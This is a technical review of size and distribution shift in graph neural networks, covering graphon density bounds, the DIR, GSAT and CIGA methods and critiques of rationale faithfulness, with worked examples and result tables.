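Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the chance that two graphs from the same graphon have noticeably different densities. Let the graphs have N₁ and N₂ nodes, let M be the number of connected patterns with at most k nodes, and choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If the environment does not affect how nodes get their attributes, the probability that any entry of the one-hot representation differs by more than ε is at most

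2M · [exp(−ε²N₁ / 8k²) + exp(−ε²N₂ / 8k²)].

The proof follows Lovász and Szegedy. If we reveal the graph one node at a time and update the expected density of a pattern after each step, each update changes the expectation by at most k/N, because only a fraction k/N of the possible assignments involve the new node. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about sums of small random steps, then bounds the probability that the final density is far from its initial expected value. Summing these probabilities over all M patterns and both graphs gives the theorem.

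The bound is very weak at realistic sizes. For graphs without attributes and k = 4, there are 10 connected patterns: one with a single node, one with two nodes, two with three and six with four. With ε = 0.1, each exponent is −N/12,800. For graphs of 80 and 140 nodes, the sizes in the Erdős–Rényi experiment, the bound is

20 × (0.994 + 0.989) ≈ 39.7.

A bound above 1 gives no information about a probability. If both graphs have the same size, the bound drops below 1 at about 47,000 nodes and below 5% at about 86,000. For the 21 connected five-node patterns used in the experiment, it would take about 149,000 nodes to reach the 5% level. A tolerance of 0.1 is also rather coarse, since the triangle density is 0.008 when p = 0.2 and 0.125 when p = 0.5.

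Actual densities can be much more stable than the theorem guarantees, because the guarantee must hold for every graphon. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with p = 0.5, the edge density has a standard deviation of about 0.009 at 80 nodes and 0.005 at 140, so a difference of 0.1 between two such graphs would be extremely unlikely. Densities vary more under some other graphons. If W is 1 when both positions are below ½ and 0 otherwise, the edge density depends on how many nodes fall in the lower half, and two independent graphs of 80 and 140 nodes differ by more than 0.1 about 15% of the time.

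A smaller k gives more stable densities but less information about W. For example, a graphon that always equals ½ has an expected edge density of 0.5, and so does one that joins all pairs within each of two equal blocks and none between them. Their triangle densities differ, at 0.125 and 0.25 respectively. Other pairs of graphons differ only in larger patterns. In the theorem, doubling k requires four times as many nodes for the same exponent, and it also increases the number of patterns.

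With attributes, the number of patterns can become unmanageable. The protein dataset DD has around 200,000 distinct patterns of four nodes, and Bevilacqua and colleagues kept only the 30,000 most common. They also found that with five or more nodes, different graphs shared a smaller proportion of their patterns.

More complex patterns also require more training graphs. Tahmasebi and Weber study rules that combine pattern measurements with the same weights at every graph size. The number of patterns of complexity k, roughly those with k edges, grows about as fast as k^k. If complex patterns' contribution to the label falls only polynomially with k, the best error any method can guarantee uniformly over all graph sizes falls only as a power of log n / log log n, where n is the number of training graphs. Ignoring the log log n term, with a power of 1, halving the error requires squaring the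 number of graphs, for example from a thousand to a million. If the contribution falls faster than exponentially, the error can fall almost as fast as 1/n. So even a rule that transfers perfectly between sizes may be practical to learn only if it depends mainly on simple patterns.

### Sparse graphs and single motifs

Graphons do not describe molecules well. A fixed graphon generates either dense graphs, in which the number of edges grows with N², or graphs with no edges (Orbanz and Roy, 2013, *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*). Molecular graphs are sparse (*Flowette*, 2026). An atom forms only a few bonds however large the molecule is, so the number of edges grows roughly in proportion to N.

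For example, a plain chain of N atoms has an edge density of 2/N, which is 0.10 for 20 atoms and 0.033 for 60. The density of three-node paths drops from 0.0053 to 0.00056. A classifier that learned from the shorter chains would meet densities three to nine times smaller in the longer ones, although their local structure is the same. Both changes fall within an absolute tolerance of 0.1. Lovász and Szegedy point out that, in the limit, the density of every pattern with at least one edge is zero.

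One possible repair is to let the edge probabilities fall as graphs grow. *The Transferability of Downsamped Sparse Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024) describes such a model, in which graphs of different sizes come from different graphons. But this breaks the assumption that the environment does not affect W. Another option is to rescale the densities to compensate for sparsity. *From Moments to Models* (2025) also fits dense graphons to sparse molecule datasets, but it treats those graphons as approximations and suggests normalized densities as an extension.

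In an appendix, Bevilacqua and colleagues define an alternative that divides by the number of matches of connected patterns instead of the number of all possible assignments. Every connected three-node pattern in a chain is a path, so the share of paths is 100% whatever the chain's length. This version suits sparse graphs better, but Theorem 1 does not cover it.

The house-and-base graphs also fall outside the model. If a graph contains exactly one house, the density of the house pattern is about 1 in 930,000 when the graph has 20 nodes and 1 in 39 million when it has 40. Densities therefore suit labels that depend on how the whole graph is wired, but predicting a label that depends on the presence of one motif requires a method that finds the motif. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail on the molecule and protein datasets NCI1, NCI109, PROTEINS and DD, where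 their representations had no consistent advantage.

### Random graphs and brain graphs

Their main experiments use data that fit the model much better. In the Erdős–Rényi task, a classifier has to decide whether a graph was generated with p = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. One version trains on 80 graphs with 80 nodes each. Another trains on graphs with 70 or 80 nodes, to give IRM two environments. Both test on 100 graphs with 140 nodes each.

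The brain task uses data from *Mapping Multiplex Hubs in Human Functional Brain Networks* (De Domenico, Sasai and Arenas, 2016). The dataset has 145 graphs, 71 from people with schizophrenia and 74 from healthy controls. Nodes are brain regions, and an edge joins two regions whose activity is sufficiently synchronized. The classifier has to identify the people with schizophrenia. All training graphs have 264 nodes. In the test set, Bevilacqua and colleagues removed random nodes from the healthy people's graphs, leaving about 178 nodes on average, and did not change the patients' graphs.

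The table gives test accuracy. GCN and PNA are GNNs that combine neighbours' vectors differently from GIN, and the kernel method feeds the one-hot densities to a different classifier.

| Method | Random graphs, one training size | Random graphs, two training sizes | Brain graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 64% | 65% | 36% |
| GIN with IRM | not applicable | 66% | not applicable |
| PNA | 65% | 64% | 61% |
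| PNA with IRM | not applicable | 65% | not applicable |
| GCN | 88% | 87% | 55% |
| GCN with IRM | not applicable | 88% | not applicable |
| Kernel on densities | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| One-hot densities | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Densities with GIN | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Densities with RPGIN | 100% | 100% | 71% |

On the random graphs, every method in the table reached 100% on new graphs of the training sizes, so the errors come from the change in size. Node degrees could plausibly explain GIN's score. The three classes have average degrees of about 16, 40 and 63 at 80 nodes, and about 28, 70 and 111 at 140 nodes. A classifier that relied on average degree would label the larger graphs with p = 0.5 as p = 0.8, and those with p = 0.2 would fall on the boundary between the two lower classes. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy would be between one third and two thirds. Averaging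 the node vectors in GIN's readout instead of adding them did not help (63%), probably because GIN still adds the neighbours' vectors in each layer.

The perfect scores confirm that densities transfer between sizes, but the task is very easy to solve with densities. The classes differ by 0.3 in edge density, which has a standard deviation below 0.01, so edge density alone separates them. Anyone who knew that the label was an edge probability could solve the task by dividing the number of edges by the number of node pairs.

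IRM's failure to help is also unsurprising. The two training sizes are close together and far from 140, and GIN already classified all the training graphs correctly at both sizes. Once a classifier is correct and confident in every environment, its loss and the IRM penalty are both close to zero, so the penalty can barely distinguish a rule based on degree from one based on density.

The brain experiment uses real graphs, but it creates the size shift artificially by removing random nodes, which favours densities. A random choice of k nodes from a random subset of a graph's nodes is also a random choice from the whole graph, so the removal leaves every expected density unchanged, whether or not a graphon generated the graph. Bevilacqua and colleagues motivate the task by noting that laboratories may divide the brain into 264, about 500 or about 1,000 regions. A finer division replaces each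 region with several smaller ones rather than adding regions at random, and the experiment did not test this kind of shift.

GIN's 36% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, because only the healthy people's graphs shrank. On unaltered graphs, its accuracy was 74%. If it kept that accuracy on the patients and misclassified every healthy person, it would score 37%, so it probably mistook nearly all the smaller graphs for those of patients. One-hot densities scored 72% on both unaltered and test graphs, as the theory predicts.

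The test set has only 20 graphs, so each counts for five percentage points of accuracy. The one-hot densities beat the best ordinary GNN, a GCN with an averaging readout that scored 65%, by 7 points, or between one and two graphs. The reported standard deviations reflect only different random starting weights on the same 20 graphs. If the true accuracy were 72%, the measured accuracy would vary by about 10 points between random samples of 20 people. The gap to GIN is large enough to be convincing, but the differences among the better methods are too small to rank them with confidence.

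### Flipped attributes

The third experiment changes graph size and node attributes together. Each graph comes from a stochastic block model with two blocks, and two nodes in the same block have an edge with probability 0.2. The classifier must predict whether the edge probability between blocks is 0.1 or 0.3. In training, nodes in the first block are red 90% of the time and blue 10%, and nodes in the second are green 90% of the time and yellow 10%. The test set reverses these proportions, so most nodes are blue or yellow. The test graphs have 40 nodes, while the training graphs have 20 nodes, a mix of 14 and 20, or a mix of 20 and 30.

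| Test accuracy | Trained on size 20 | Sizes 14 and 20 | Sizes 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 64% | 66% | 74% |
| GIN with IRM | not applicable | 64% | 75% |
| GCN | 62% | 55% | 73% |
| GCN with IRM | not applicable | 65% | 84% |
| One-hot densities | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Densities with GIN and attribute penalty | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| Densities with RPGIN and attribute penalty | 100% | 95% | 93% |

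One-hot densities fail here because the environment changes the attributes, which violates the condition in Theorem 1. In training, 81% of the edges between blocks join a red node to a green one, but in the test set only 1% do. Blue–yellow edges have the opposite frequencies. The one-hot classifier treats the two kinds of edge as unrelated, so what it learns about red–green edges does not help it with blue–yellow ones.

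The attribute penalty gives the two kinds of edge similar vectors, and both methods that used it did far better. Bevilacqua and colleagues report no benefit from IRM in this experiment. GCN did score about 10 points higher with IRM in both settings, but this may be chance, because its accuracy varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 19 points. IRM also couldn't use the training data to learn about the change in colours, because the colour proportions were the same in both training environments.

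Bevilacqua and colleagues argue that the penalty is better than deleting attributes because it can merge red with blue while keeping both distinct from green and yellow, but this task does not require that distinction. If the blocks are equally large, a 40-node graph has 116 edges on average when the edge probability between blocks is 0.1 and 196 when it is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 10 to 12. Edge density alone would therefore classify nearly every test graph correctly. The comparison has no baseline that ignores colour, so the gain could come from selective merging or from ignoring the attributes.

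## Discovering invariant rationales by swapping subgraphs

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents DIR, a method that trains a GNN to find the motif that determines a label, which subgraph densities cannot do. DIR does not need environment labels because it creates artificial environments. It splits each training graph into a rationale and a leftover, then pairs the rationale with leftovers from other graphs.

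### The condition and the objective

In DIR's causal graph, C and S are the causal and non-causal parts of the graph itself, not hidden variables, and C alone again determines the label Y. C and S may be independent, C may influence S, or an outside factor may influence both. In all three cases,

Y is independent of S given C.

To someone who has seen the motif, the base gives no further information about the label.

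The two-piece graphs violate this condition. Their base depends on the label rather than on the motif, so even in a graph with a house, a star raises the odds of +1 from 3:1 to 17:1. Chen and colleagues (2022) call C *fully informative* if DIR's condition holds and *partially informative* if S depends directly on Y. They object that DIR and an earlier method based on information theory suit only the fully informative case.

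Let R_s(h) be the risk of model h after an intervention that gives every graph the same leftover s. DIR minimizes

the average of R_s(h) over s + λ · the variance of R_s(h) over s.

This is the V-REx objective with interventions in place of observed environments. A model that uses only C has the same risk for every s, so the variance of its risk is zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the true labelling rule satisfies both parts of the objective, and that no other model does if only one subgraph can serve as C. The proof assumes the correct split into C and S, but DIR has to estimate that split during training. If the estimate is wrong, swapping can provably destroy the true signal.

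### One training step

An example graph has 36 edges and consists of a six-edge house and a tree. The possible labels are house, cycle and crane. In the training data, most houses are on trees, most cycles on ladders and most cranes on wheels.

1. A first GNN computes a vector z for each node. The edge between nodes i and j gets the importance σ(z_i · z_j), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
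2. DIR keeps a fixed fraction r of the edges, those with the highest importance, as the rationale. With r = 0.25 it keeps nine edges, at best the whole house and three edges of the tree. The other 27 form the leftover.
3. The leftover goes into a memory bank with the leftovers of other training graphs.
4. A second GNN encodes rationales and leftovers separately. One classifier predicts the label from the rationale, and another predicts it from the leftover.
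5. DIR pairs the rationale with a leftover from the bank, such as a wheel from a crane graph. It does not build the combined graph, but multiplies the rationale's score for each class by σ of the leftover's score for that class.
6. The loss of this joint prediction updates both GNNs and the rationale classifier. A separate loss updates only the leftover classifier, so that learning to recognize bases does not affect the shared encoder.

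Suppose the rationale gets a score of 2 for house and 1 for every other class. The classifier for the leftover subgraph has learned the shortcut, so it gives 2 to the class that usually goes with a base and −1 to the others.

| Leftover paired with the house | Multipliers for cycle, house, crane | Probability of house | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 58% | 0.55 |
| tree | 0.27, 0.88, 0.27 | 69% | 0.37 |
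| wheel | 0.27, 0.27, 0.88 | 32% | 1.15 |

With the tree, the shortcut already favours the right label, so the loss is small and the rationale classifier learns little. The loss is large with the wheel, which pushes the model to recognize the house itself. Because a leftover from another graph cannot reliably supply information that the rationale lacks, training also encourages the first GNN to keep the whole house. DIR uses only the rationale classifier at test time.

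The variance term has less effect in this example than the theory suggests. DIR first averages the loss over a batch of graphs for each leftover, then takes the variance of these averages. A tree lowers the loss for houses and raises it for cycles and cranes, while a wheel lowers it for cranes and raises it for the other two. If the classes are equally common and equally easy, the average is 0.89 for every base, so the variance is zero. The term then responds only to less symmetric differences, such as a leftover classifier that is more confident about trees than about wheels.

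### Results on Spurious-Motif

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset of 18,000 graphs with these three motifs and three bases. Each training graph gets a motif C at random, with equal probabilities, and then a base S with probability

P(S) = b if S is the base that matches C, and (1 − b)/2 for each of the other two bases.

With b = 1/3, the base is unrelated to the label. With b = 0.9, 90% of houses are on trees, 5% on ladders and 5% on wheels. The test set combines motifs and bases at random. Its graphs are also larger, with 131 edges on average against 35 in training, so the dataset combines a size shift with the loss of the correlation between base and label.

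The table gives test accuracy and, in the last row, the share of DIR's five highest-ranked edges that belong to the motif.

| | b = 1/3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| IRM with random environments | 42.3% | 41.3% | 40.2% | 35.1% |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| DIR | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
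| DIR, precision of top five edges | 26% | 26% | 25% | 19% |

DIR beats ERM by four to six points at every level of bias, and most of the gain remains without the variance term. But DIR still mislabels more than half of the test graphs, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. ERM reaches only 43% when the training data contain no shortcut, so most of its errors must have a cause other than the shortcut, perhaps the size shift or a GNN that recognizes motifs poorly.

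DIR's rationales are also far from the true motifs. About a quarter of its top-ranked edges are correct, compared with 13% to 18% for a GNN with ordinary attention weights. When the motif is a house, randomly chosen edges would be correct about 17% of the time in an average training graph and 5% in an average test graph.

In this experiment, Wu and colleagues used validation graphs without the spurious correlation to decide when to stop training. This gave all methods some help that someone with only biased data would not have.

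In the first stage of training, the variance of the risks rose and the precision of the rationales rose sharply. In the second, the variance fell almost to zero while precision improved only slowly. The rationales halfway through training were already very similar to the final ones, so Wu and colleagues conclude that DIR first learns what to select and then mainly improves the classifier. Setting λ too high disrupts the balance between the two stages, and test performance dropped sharply when they did so.

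The memory bank is also limited to patterns from the training set, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so swapping never trains the model on a new base such as a star. They suggest adding likely patterns by hand, which requires knowing in advance what might change.

### A fixed fraction for motifs of different sizes

Several subgraphs can satisfy DIR's condition, since a house with a few tree edges determines the label as well as the house alone. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest, but finding it is intractable in general. They therefore fix the fraction r at 0.25 for Spurious-Motif, 0.6 for sentences represented as graphs of words, and 0.8 for molecules and images of digits.

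A fraction that suits the training graphs may not suit larger ones. In the 36-edge graph, a perfect ranking of the edges gives a rationale with six house edges and three tree edges. In a test graph with 132 edges, DIR keeps 33, of which at least 27 come from the base. The classifier therefore trains on rationales that are at most two-thirds house, then has to label rationales that are at most about 18% house. This could account for part of DIR's low accuracy on the larger graphs. In a graph with fewer than 24 edges, r = 0.25 keeps too few edges to include the whole house.

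Real causal parts also vary in size within a dataset, so no single fraction fits them all. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give the example of solubility in water. A single chlorine atom can make a molecule less soluble, but so can a group with ten carbon atoms, and a molecule may contain several such groups in different places.

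### Limiting information with noise

Miao and colleagues' method, GSAT (graph stochastic attention), does not fix the size of the rationale. A GNN computes a probability p for each edge, and each training pass keeps the edge with that probability. A classifier then predicts the label from the thinned graph. Besides the classification loss, each edge incurs a penalty of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

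where q is a target rate, usually 0.7. The penalty is zero at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. Leaving an edge random therefore costs nothing, and it is worth raising p to 1 only if losing the edge would harm the prediction enough. The edges with the highest p form the rationale. Keeping all six edges of a house costs about 2.1 whether the graph has 36 edges or 132, so the selection does not have to grow with the graph.

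The penalty approximates an *information bottleneck*, which chooses a subgraph G_S to maximize

I(G_S; Y) − β · I(G_S; G).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. Miao and colleagues prove that the true subgraph maximizes this objective for any β between 0 and 1 if Y = f(G_S) + ε, where f is invertible and the noise ε is independent of the graph. Under this assumption, as in DIR, the rest of the graph gives no further information about the label once the true subgraph is known.

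The proof also assumes that the label identifies the subgraph, which label noise can prevent. Suppose two motifs are equally common and noise flips 10% of the labels. The motif then gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and 1 bit about the graph. For any β above 0.53, the objective is higher for a subgraph that is the same in every graph, and so gives no information, than for the motif. The guarantee is therefore safest when the labels have no noise.

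The two-piece graphs fall outside this causal model. In the pooled data, the base gives 0.39 bits about the label and the motif gives 0.19, while each gives 1 bit about the graph. The base alone therefore scores higher than the motif alone for every β. DIR also favors the base, because a classifier that uses the base as its rationale makes fewer training errors and swapping the motifs does not change its predictions.

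GSAT did much better than DIR on Spurious-Motif, which fits the assumption. With the GNN that Wu and colleagues used, GSAT reached 53.3%, 56.5% and 53.1% accuracy for b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The precision of its top five edges was 52%, 50% and 42%, about twice DIR's.

Other results make it less clear that the information penalty was responsible. Miao and colleagues repeated the test with GIN, which scored 38.6% at b = 0.9 alone and 44.2% with GSAT. GIN scored 49.8% with random edge-dropping but no penalty. The penalty made the edge ranking match the true motifs more closely, but it did not improve accuracy at this level of bias. DIR scored 37.6% in the same setting, slightly below plain GIN.

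The choice of GNN mattered more than either method. With ordinary training, PNA, which combines neighbours' vectors in several ways, reached 61.4% accuracy at b = 0.9, higher than DIR or GSAT reached on the weaker GNNs. Adding GSAT to PNA lowered this to 57.0%, a drop somewhat larger than the standard deviation between runs (3 to 4 points).

### Whether the selected subgraph is the cause

A rationale can fail because it is not the true causal part or because the model does not rely on it alone. Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest the first problem in their dataset of sentences, where the label is positive or negative sentiment. The leftover classifier reached 81.1% test accuracy, about two points less than the rationale classifier. The discarded words were nearly as informative as the selected ones, so the split did not isolate the cause of the label. On the HIV molecules, by contrast,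 the leftover classifier scored 51.1%, close to chance, and the rationale classifier scored 77.1%.

The second doubt concerns *faithfulness*. A rationale is *sufficient* if changing the rest of the graph does not change the prediction, and *necessary* if changing the rationale does. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can select exactly the invariant subgraph and still fail to make invariant predictions if that subgraph is not sufficient. Information about the base can leak into the prediction when the selector gives unimportant edges low weights instead of removing them, when the readout adds up all the nodes, or when the classifier receives node vectors that the selector has already mixed with their neighbours'.

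Leakage also occurs through the selection, because a different base may cause the selector to choose different edges even if the classifier receives only the rationale. DIR selects each rationale from the original graph and swaps the rest of the graph afterwards, so the selector is not trained to find the same house when the base is a wheel.

Azzolin and colleagues combined sufficiency and necessity into a score from 0 to 100. On a motif dataset with unfamiliar bases, GSAT and LECI both scored 58, with accuracies of 75% and 85%. On sentence graphs they scored 22 and 26, although accuracy was about 80%. Sentiment may not depend on a small part of the sentence, in which case a low score reflects the task as well as the method. The scores also depend on which changes to the graph the test allows, and the same methods ranked differently under different choices.

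Part of GSAT's problem is a shortcut in its computation. The model should average its predictions over many graphs with randomly removed edges. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* that such methods instead make one prediction from a graph whose edges have the weights p. The two results differ because a GNN with several layers multiplies weights. For example, a message that travels along an edge and back contributes 0.5 on average if the edge is present half the time, but 0.25 if the edge always has weight 0.5. On two datasets, the predictions of a model that averaged over samples were two to three times as sensitive to changes in the selected subgraph as GSAT's.

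A more serious failure occurs when the rationale merely encodes the label. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the label depends on whether a graph has more red or blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. The classifier can then predict every label correctly from the selected node's colour, even though that node has nothing to do with the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT and several similar models can reach the lowest possible risk with such rationales.

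The theorem does not cover DIR, but a small selection fraction produced the same behaviour. On the red and blue graphs, reducing the fraction from 50% to 1% lowered DIR's accuracy only from 99.8% to 98.0%, and its rationales consisted of green and violet nodes. On sentence graphs, reducing it from 60% to 10% lowered accuracy by about two points, and the rationales highlighted punctuation and common function words. Too large a fraction lets the base into the rationale, but too small a fraction can reward this kind of code. A small fraction can also prevent learning. On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, it reduced accuracy from 76% to 54%.

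These fractions were deliberately small, and ordinary training does not always lead to such codes. For example, GSAT correctly selected the digits in graphs made from images. To detect bad rationales, Azzolin and colleagues propose keeping the rationale, adding back various parts of the original graph and checking whether the prediction changes. This test rejected 70% of DIR's rationales on the red and blue graphs and 50% on the sentences. It can also reject a good rationale if the partial graphs are unlike those the model was trained on.

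Faithfulness also conflicts with the preference for a small rationale. Suppose a graph contains two houses. One is enough to determine the label, but removing it doesn't change the label because the other remains. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest subgraphs that determine a label can have zero faithfulness on some tasks.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes to judge a selected subgraph by how useful it is under a shift. The method trains a second GNN and penalizes it according to how strongly its prediction depends on nodes outside the subgraph. The score is this GNN's percentage improvement over an ordinary GNN on shifted data. Unlike a faithfulness score, it does not increase merely because the subgraph matches the first model's behavior.

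The experiments covered 11,200 trained models and eight methods that explain a GNN after training, but not DIR or GSAT. With the true motifs or chemists' annotations as explanations, one type of GNN improved on every reported split, by 0.01% to 10.6%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because each is the best result among the available test splits. Correct annotations sometimes made GIN perform worse. On graphs with triangle motifs, many explanation methods scored exactly zero because the procedure reduced their output to a path of three nodes, which matched almost every node and left nothing to penalize. A low score can therefore reflect a poor explanation, an unsuitable GNN or a fault in the matching step.

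## Contrastive extraction of the invariant subgraph

Like DIR, CIGA (Causality Inspired Invariant Graph Learning) selects a rationale, classifies the graph from it, and needs no environment labels. It compares the rationales of different graphs, rather than recombining their parts as DIR does, and favours a selection that looks alike in graphs with the same label. Chen and colleagues proposed CIGA in the 2022 paper that introduced the model with C, S and E. DIR was designed only for spurious parts that depend on the invariant cause, and they wanted a method that would also work when the spurious part depends on the label.

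### Two origins of the spurious part

Both structures follow the model with C, S and E, and differ only in the equation for S:

- *fully informative*: S = f(C, E), so the base depends on the motif and the environment;
- *partially informative*: S = f(Y, E), so the base depends on the label and the environment.

Chen and colleagues omit noise from these equations, but the distinction depends on it. If C determined Y exactly, S could add no information about Y in either structure.

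Suppose a motif agrees with the label in 75% of graphs. In the first column below, the base agrees with the motif in 90% of graphs. The second column shows the pooled two-piece data.

| | Base depends on the motif | Base depends on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Base agrees with the label | 70% | 85% |
| Probability of +1 for a house on a star | 75% | 94% |
| Probability of +1 for a house on a path | 75% | 35% |

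A molecule dataset could have either structure or combine the two. If a laboratory usually attaches an active group to one ring system because the synthesis is easy, the ring system depends on the group and gives no further information about activity once the group is known. A laboratory might instead test small molecules, enlarge those that test positive, and record each enlarged molecule with its original test result. Size then depends on the recorded result, including any measurement errors, so it helps predict the label even when the group is known.

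*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) introduced this distinction to explain why IRM works on some tasks and not others. In the partially informative case, environments can expose the shortcut, as in the two-piece example, so IRM sometimes succeeds. In the fully informative case, the best classifier for the training data already ignores the base, but other classifiers may fit the data equally well.

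Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two binary features. The label always equals the invariant feature, and the spurious feature usually agrees with it. A classifier gives these features weights of 2 and 1 and predicts 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 1.5, half the sum of the weights. It is right on every training example in every environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint when the risk is the error rate, and adding more environments of the same kind cannot rule it out. But if the spurious feature is 2 in a test environment, the weighted sum is at least 2 and the classifier always predicts 1. In a GNN that sums node vectors, a larger base could have this effect.

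The structure also determines whether the right subgraph can be reliably identified by how much information it provides about the label. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) proves that in the partially informative case, S may provide more information about the label than C, less, or the same amount. A method that looks for the most informative subgraph can then favor the base over the motif, as GSAT's objective does on the two-piece graphs.

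### Deriving the objective

CIGA splits the classifier into a *featurizer*, which selects a subgraph Ĝ_c, and a second GNN, which predicts the label from it. Chen and colleagues start from the objective

maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y), with Ĝ_c independent of E.

In practice, maximizing this mutual information means minimizing the ordinary classification loss. The independence condition is meant to keep the base out of the selection. Without it, the featurizer could replace part of the house with an equally informative part of the base, or add the base for its extra information.

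The condition cannot be imposed directly when E is unobserved, so Chen and colleagues look for another property of the invariant subgraph. Two graphs have the same kind of motif exactly when they have the same C, even if they come from different environments. Their bases may differ when C is the same and may match when C is different. The right selection should therefore make graphs with the same C look alike and graphs with different C look different.

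C is also hidden, so the label takes its place. The requirement that different classes look different then becomes redundant, because a selection that looked the same in every class could not predict the label. This gives the first version of the method, CIGAv1:

maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y), where Ĝ_c maximizes I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) among subgraphs of size at most s_c.

Here G̃_c is the subgraph the featurizer selects from another random training graph with the same label. Without the size limit, the whole graph would be a solution.

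Replacing C with Y leaves a gap in the formal argument. Two graphs drawn independently from the same class give no information about each other once the label is known, so I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) is zero whichever subgraphs are selected. The argument would work if a class had several possible causes and the pairs were known to share the same C, such as two active molecules with the same active group. Training avoids the problem because its contrastive loss instead measures how much more alike the selected subgraphs are within classes than between them.

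The second version, CIGAv2, is meant to work without knowing s_c. It also rewards information in the leftover subgraph Ĝ_s:

maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y) + I(Ĝ_s; Y), with I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y),

where Ĝ_c again maximizes the agreement between graphs of the same class. Moving the base into the leftover makes the leftover more informative. The inequality prevents the motif from moving there too.

For example, in Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, the three equally common labels have 1.58 bits of information. The motif provides all of it, and the base provides 1.02 bits.

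| Selected subgraph | Information in selection | Information in leftover | Sum | Meets the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole graph | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | yes |
| motif | 1.58 | 1.02 | 2.60 | yes |
| base | 1.02 | 1.58 | 2.60 | no |

However, selecting the house and half the tree also reaches 2.60 if the other half is still recognizable as a tree. The extra term removes a piece of the base from the selection only if the leftover needs that piece to predict the label. With b = 1/3, the base gives no information about the label, so selecting the whole graph is as good as selecting the motif.

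### The loss used in training

The featurizer scores and selects edges in the same way as DIR's first GNN. The full training loss is

classification loss of the rationale + α · contrastive loss + β · leftover loss,

and CIGAv1 omits the last term. Let h be the vector for one graph's selected subgraph, h⁺ the vector for a graph with the same label, and h₁, …, h_M the vectors for graphs with other labels in the same batch. The contrastive loss is

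−log [ exp φ(h, h⁺) / (exp φ(h, h⁺) + the sum of exp φ(h, hᵢ) over i) ],

where φ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Suppose a graph with a house motif on a tree base is compared with a house on a ladder, a cycle on a tree and a crane on a wheel, and that identical pieces have similarity 1 and different pieces 0. If the featurizer selects motifs, only the other house matches, and the loss is −log(e/(e + 2)) = 0.55. If it selects bases, only the cycle graph matches, and the loss is 1.55. But if the second house is also on a tree and the cycle is on a ladder, selecting bases also gives a loss of 0.55.

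The loss can thus distinguish the motif from the base only through graphs that break the usual pairing. In Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, two graphs share a base 81.5% of the time if they have the same label and 9% of the time if they don't. Graphs share a motif exactly when they have the same label, so the loss favours the motif. In the pooled two-piece data, graphs with the same label share a base 74.5% of the time but a motif only 62.5% of the time, so the loss favours the base.

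The leftover loss implements the inequality in CIGAv2. A separate classifier predicts the label from the leftover, and its loss counts only for graphs where it is at least as large as the rationale's loss. If the rationale has a loss of 0.3 and the leftover 0.8, training tries to make the leftover more predictive. If the leftover's loss falls to 0.2, the term switches off for that graph. (One formula in the paper reverses this comparison, and the formula for the full loss omits the minus sign of the contrastive term. The version here is the one that fits the objective.)

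One implementation choice weakens CIGA's connection to its theory. CIGAv2 is supposed to work without knowing the size of the invariant subgraph, but the experiments used the same fixed selection fraction for both versions (0.25 on Spurious-Motif). Chen and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of CIGAv2's extra term. The fixed fraction also gives CIGA the same problem as DIR when test graphs are much larger than the training graphs.

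Second, the rationale classifier by default receives node vectors that the featurizer has already mixed with those of neighbouring nodes, so information about the base can leak into the prediction. On graphs made from coloured digits, Chen and colleagues found that the classifier easily overfitted to the colours when given these vectors, so they gave it the original node features instead. The version of CIGA in GOOD's code library also uses the featurizer's vectors by default but offers the original features as an option.

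### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that every solution to either objective gives an *invariant GNN*, one that minimizes the largest risk over all environments. The theorem assumes that all environments share the generating process above, with either structure, and that the following conditions hold.

| Assumption | Meaning | Whether real data can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
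| Invertible generation of G_c | The invariant subgraph reveals the value of C | No, because C is hidden |
| Invertible assembly of G | The whole graph reveals which part is G_c and which is G_s | Only partly, with expert annotations |
| Equally sized environments | Every training environment has the same number of graphs | Only with environment labels |
| H(C given Y) ≤ H(S given Y) | C varies no more than S among graphs with the same label | Not without knowing both C and S |
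| Equal subgraph sizes (CIGAv1 only) | G_c has size s_c in every graph | Only with annotated subgraphs |

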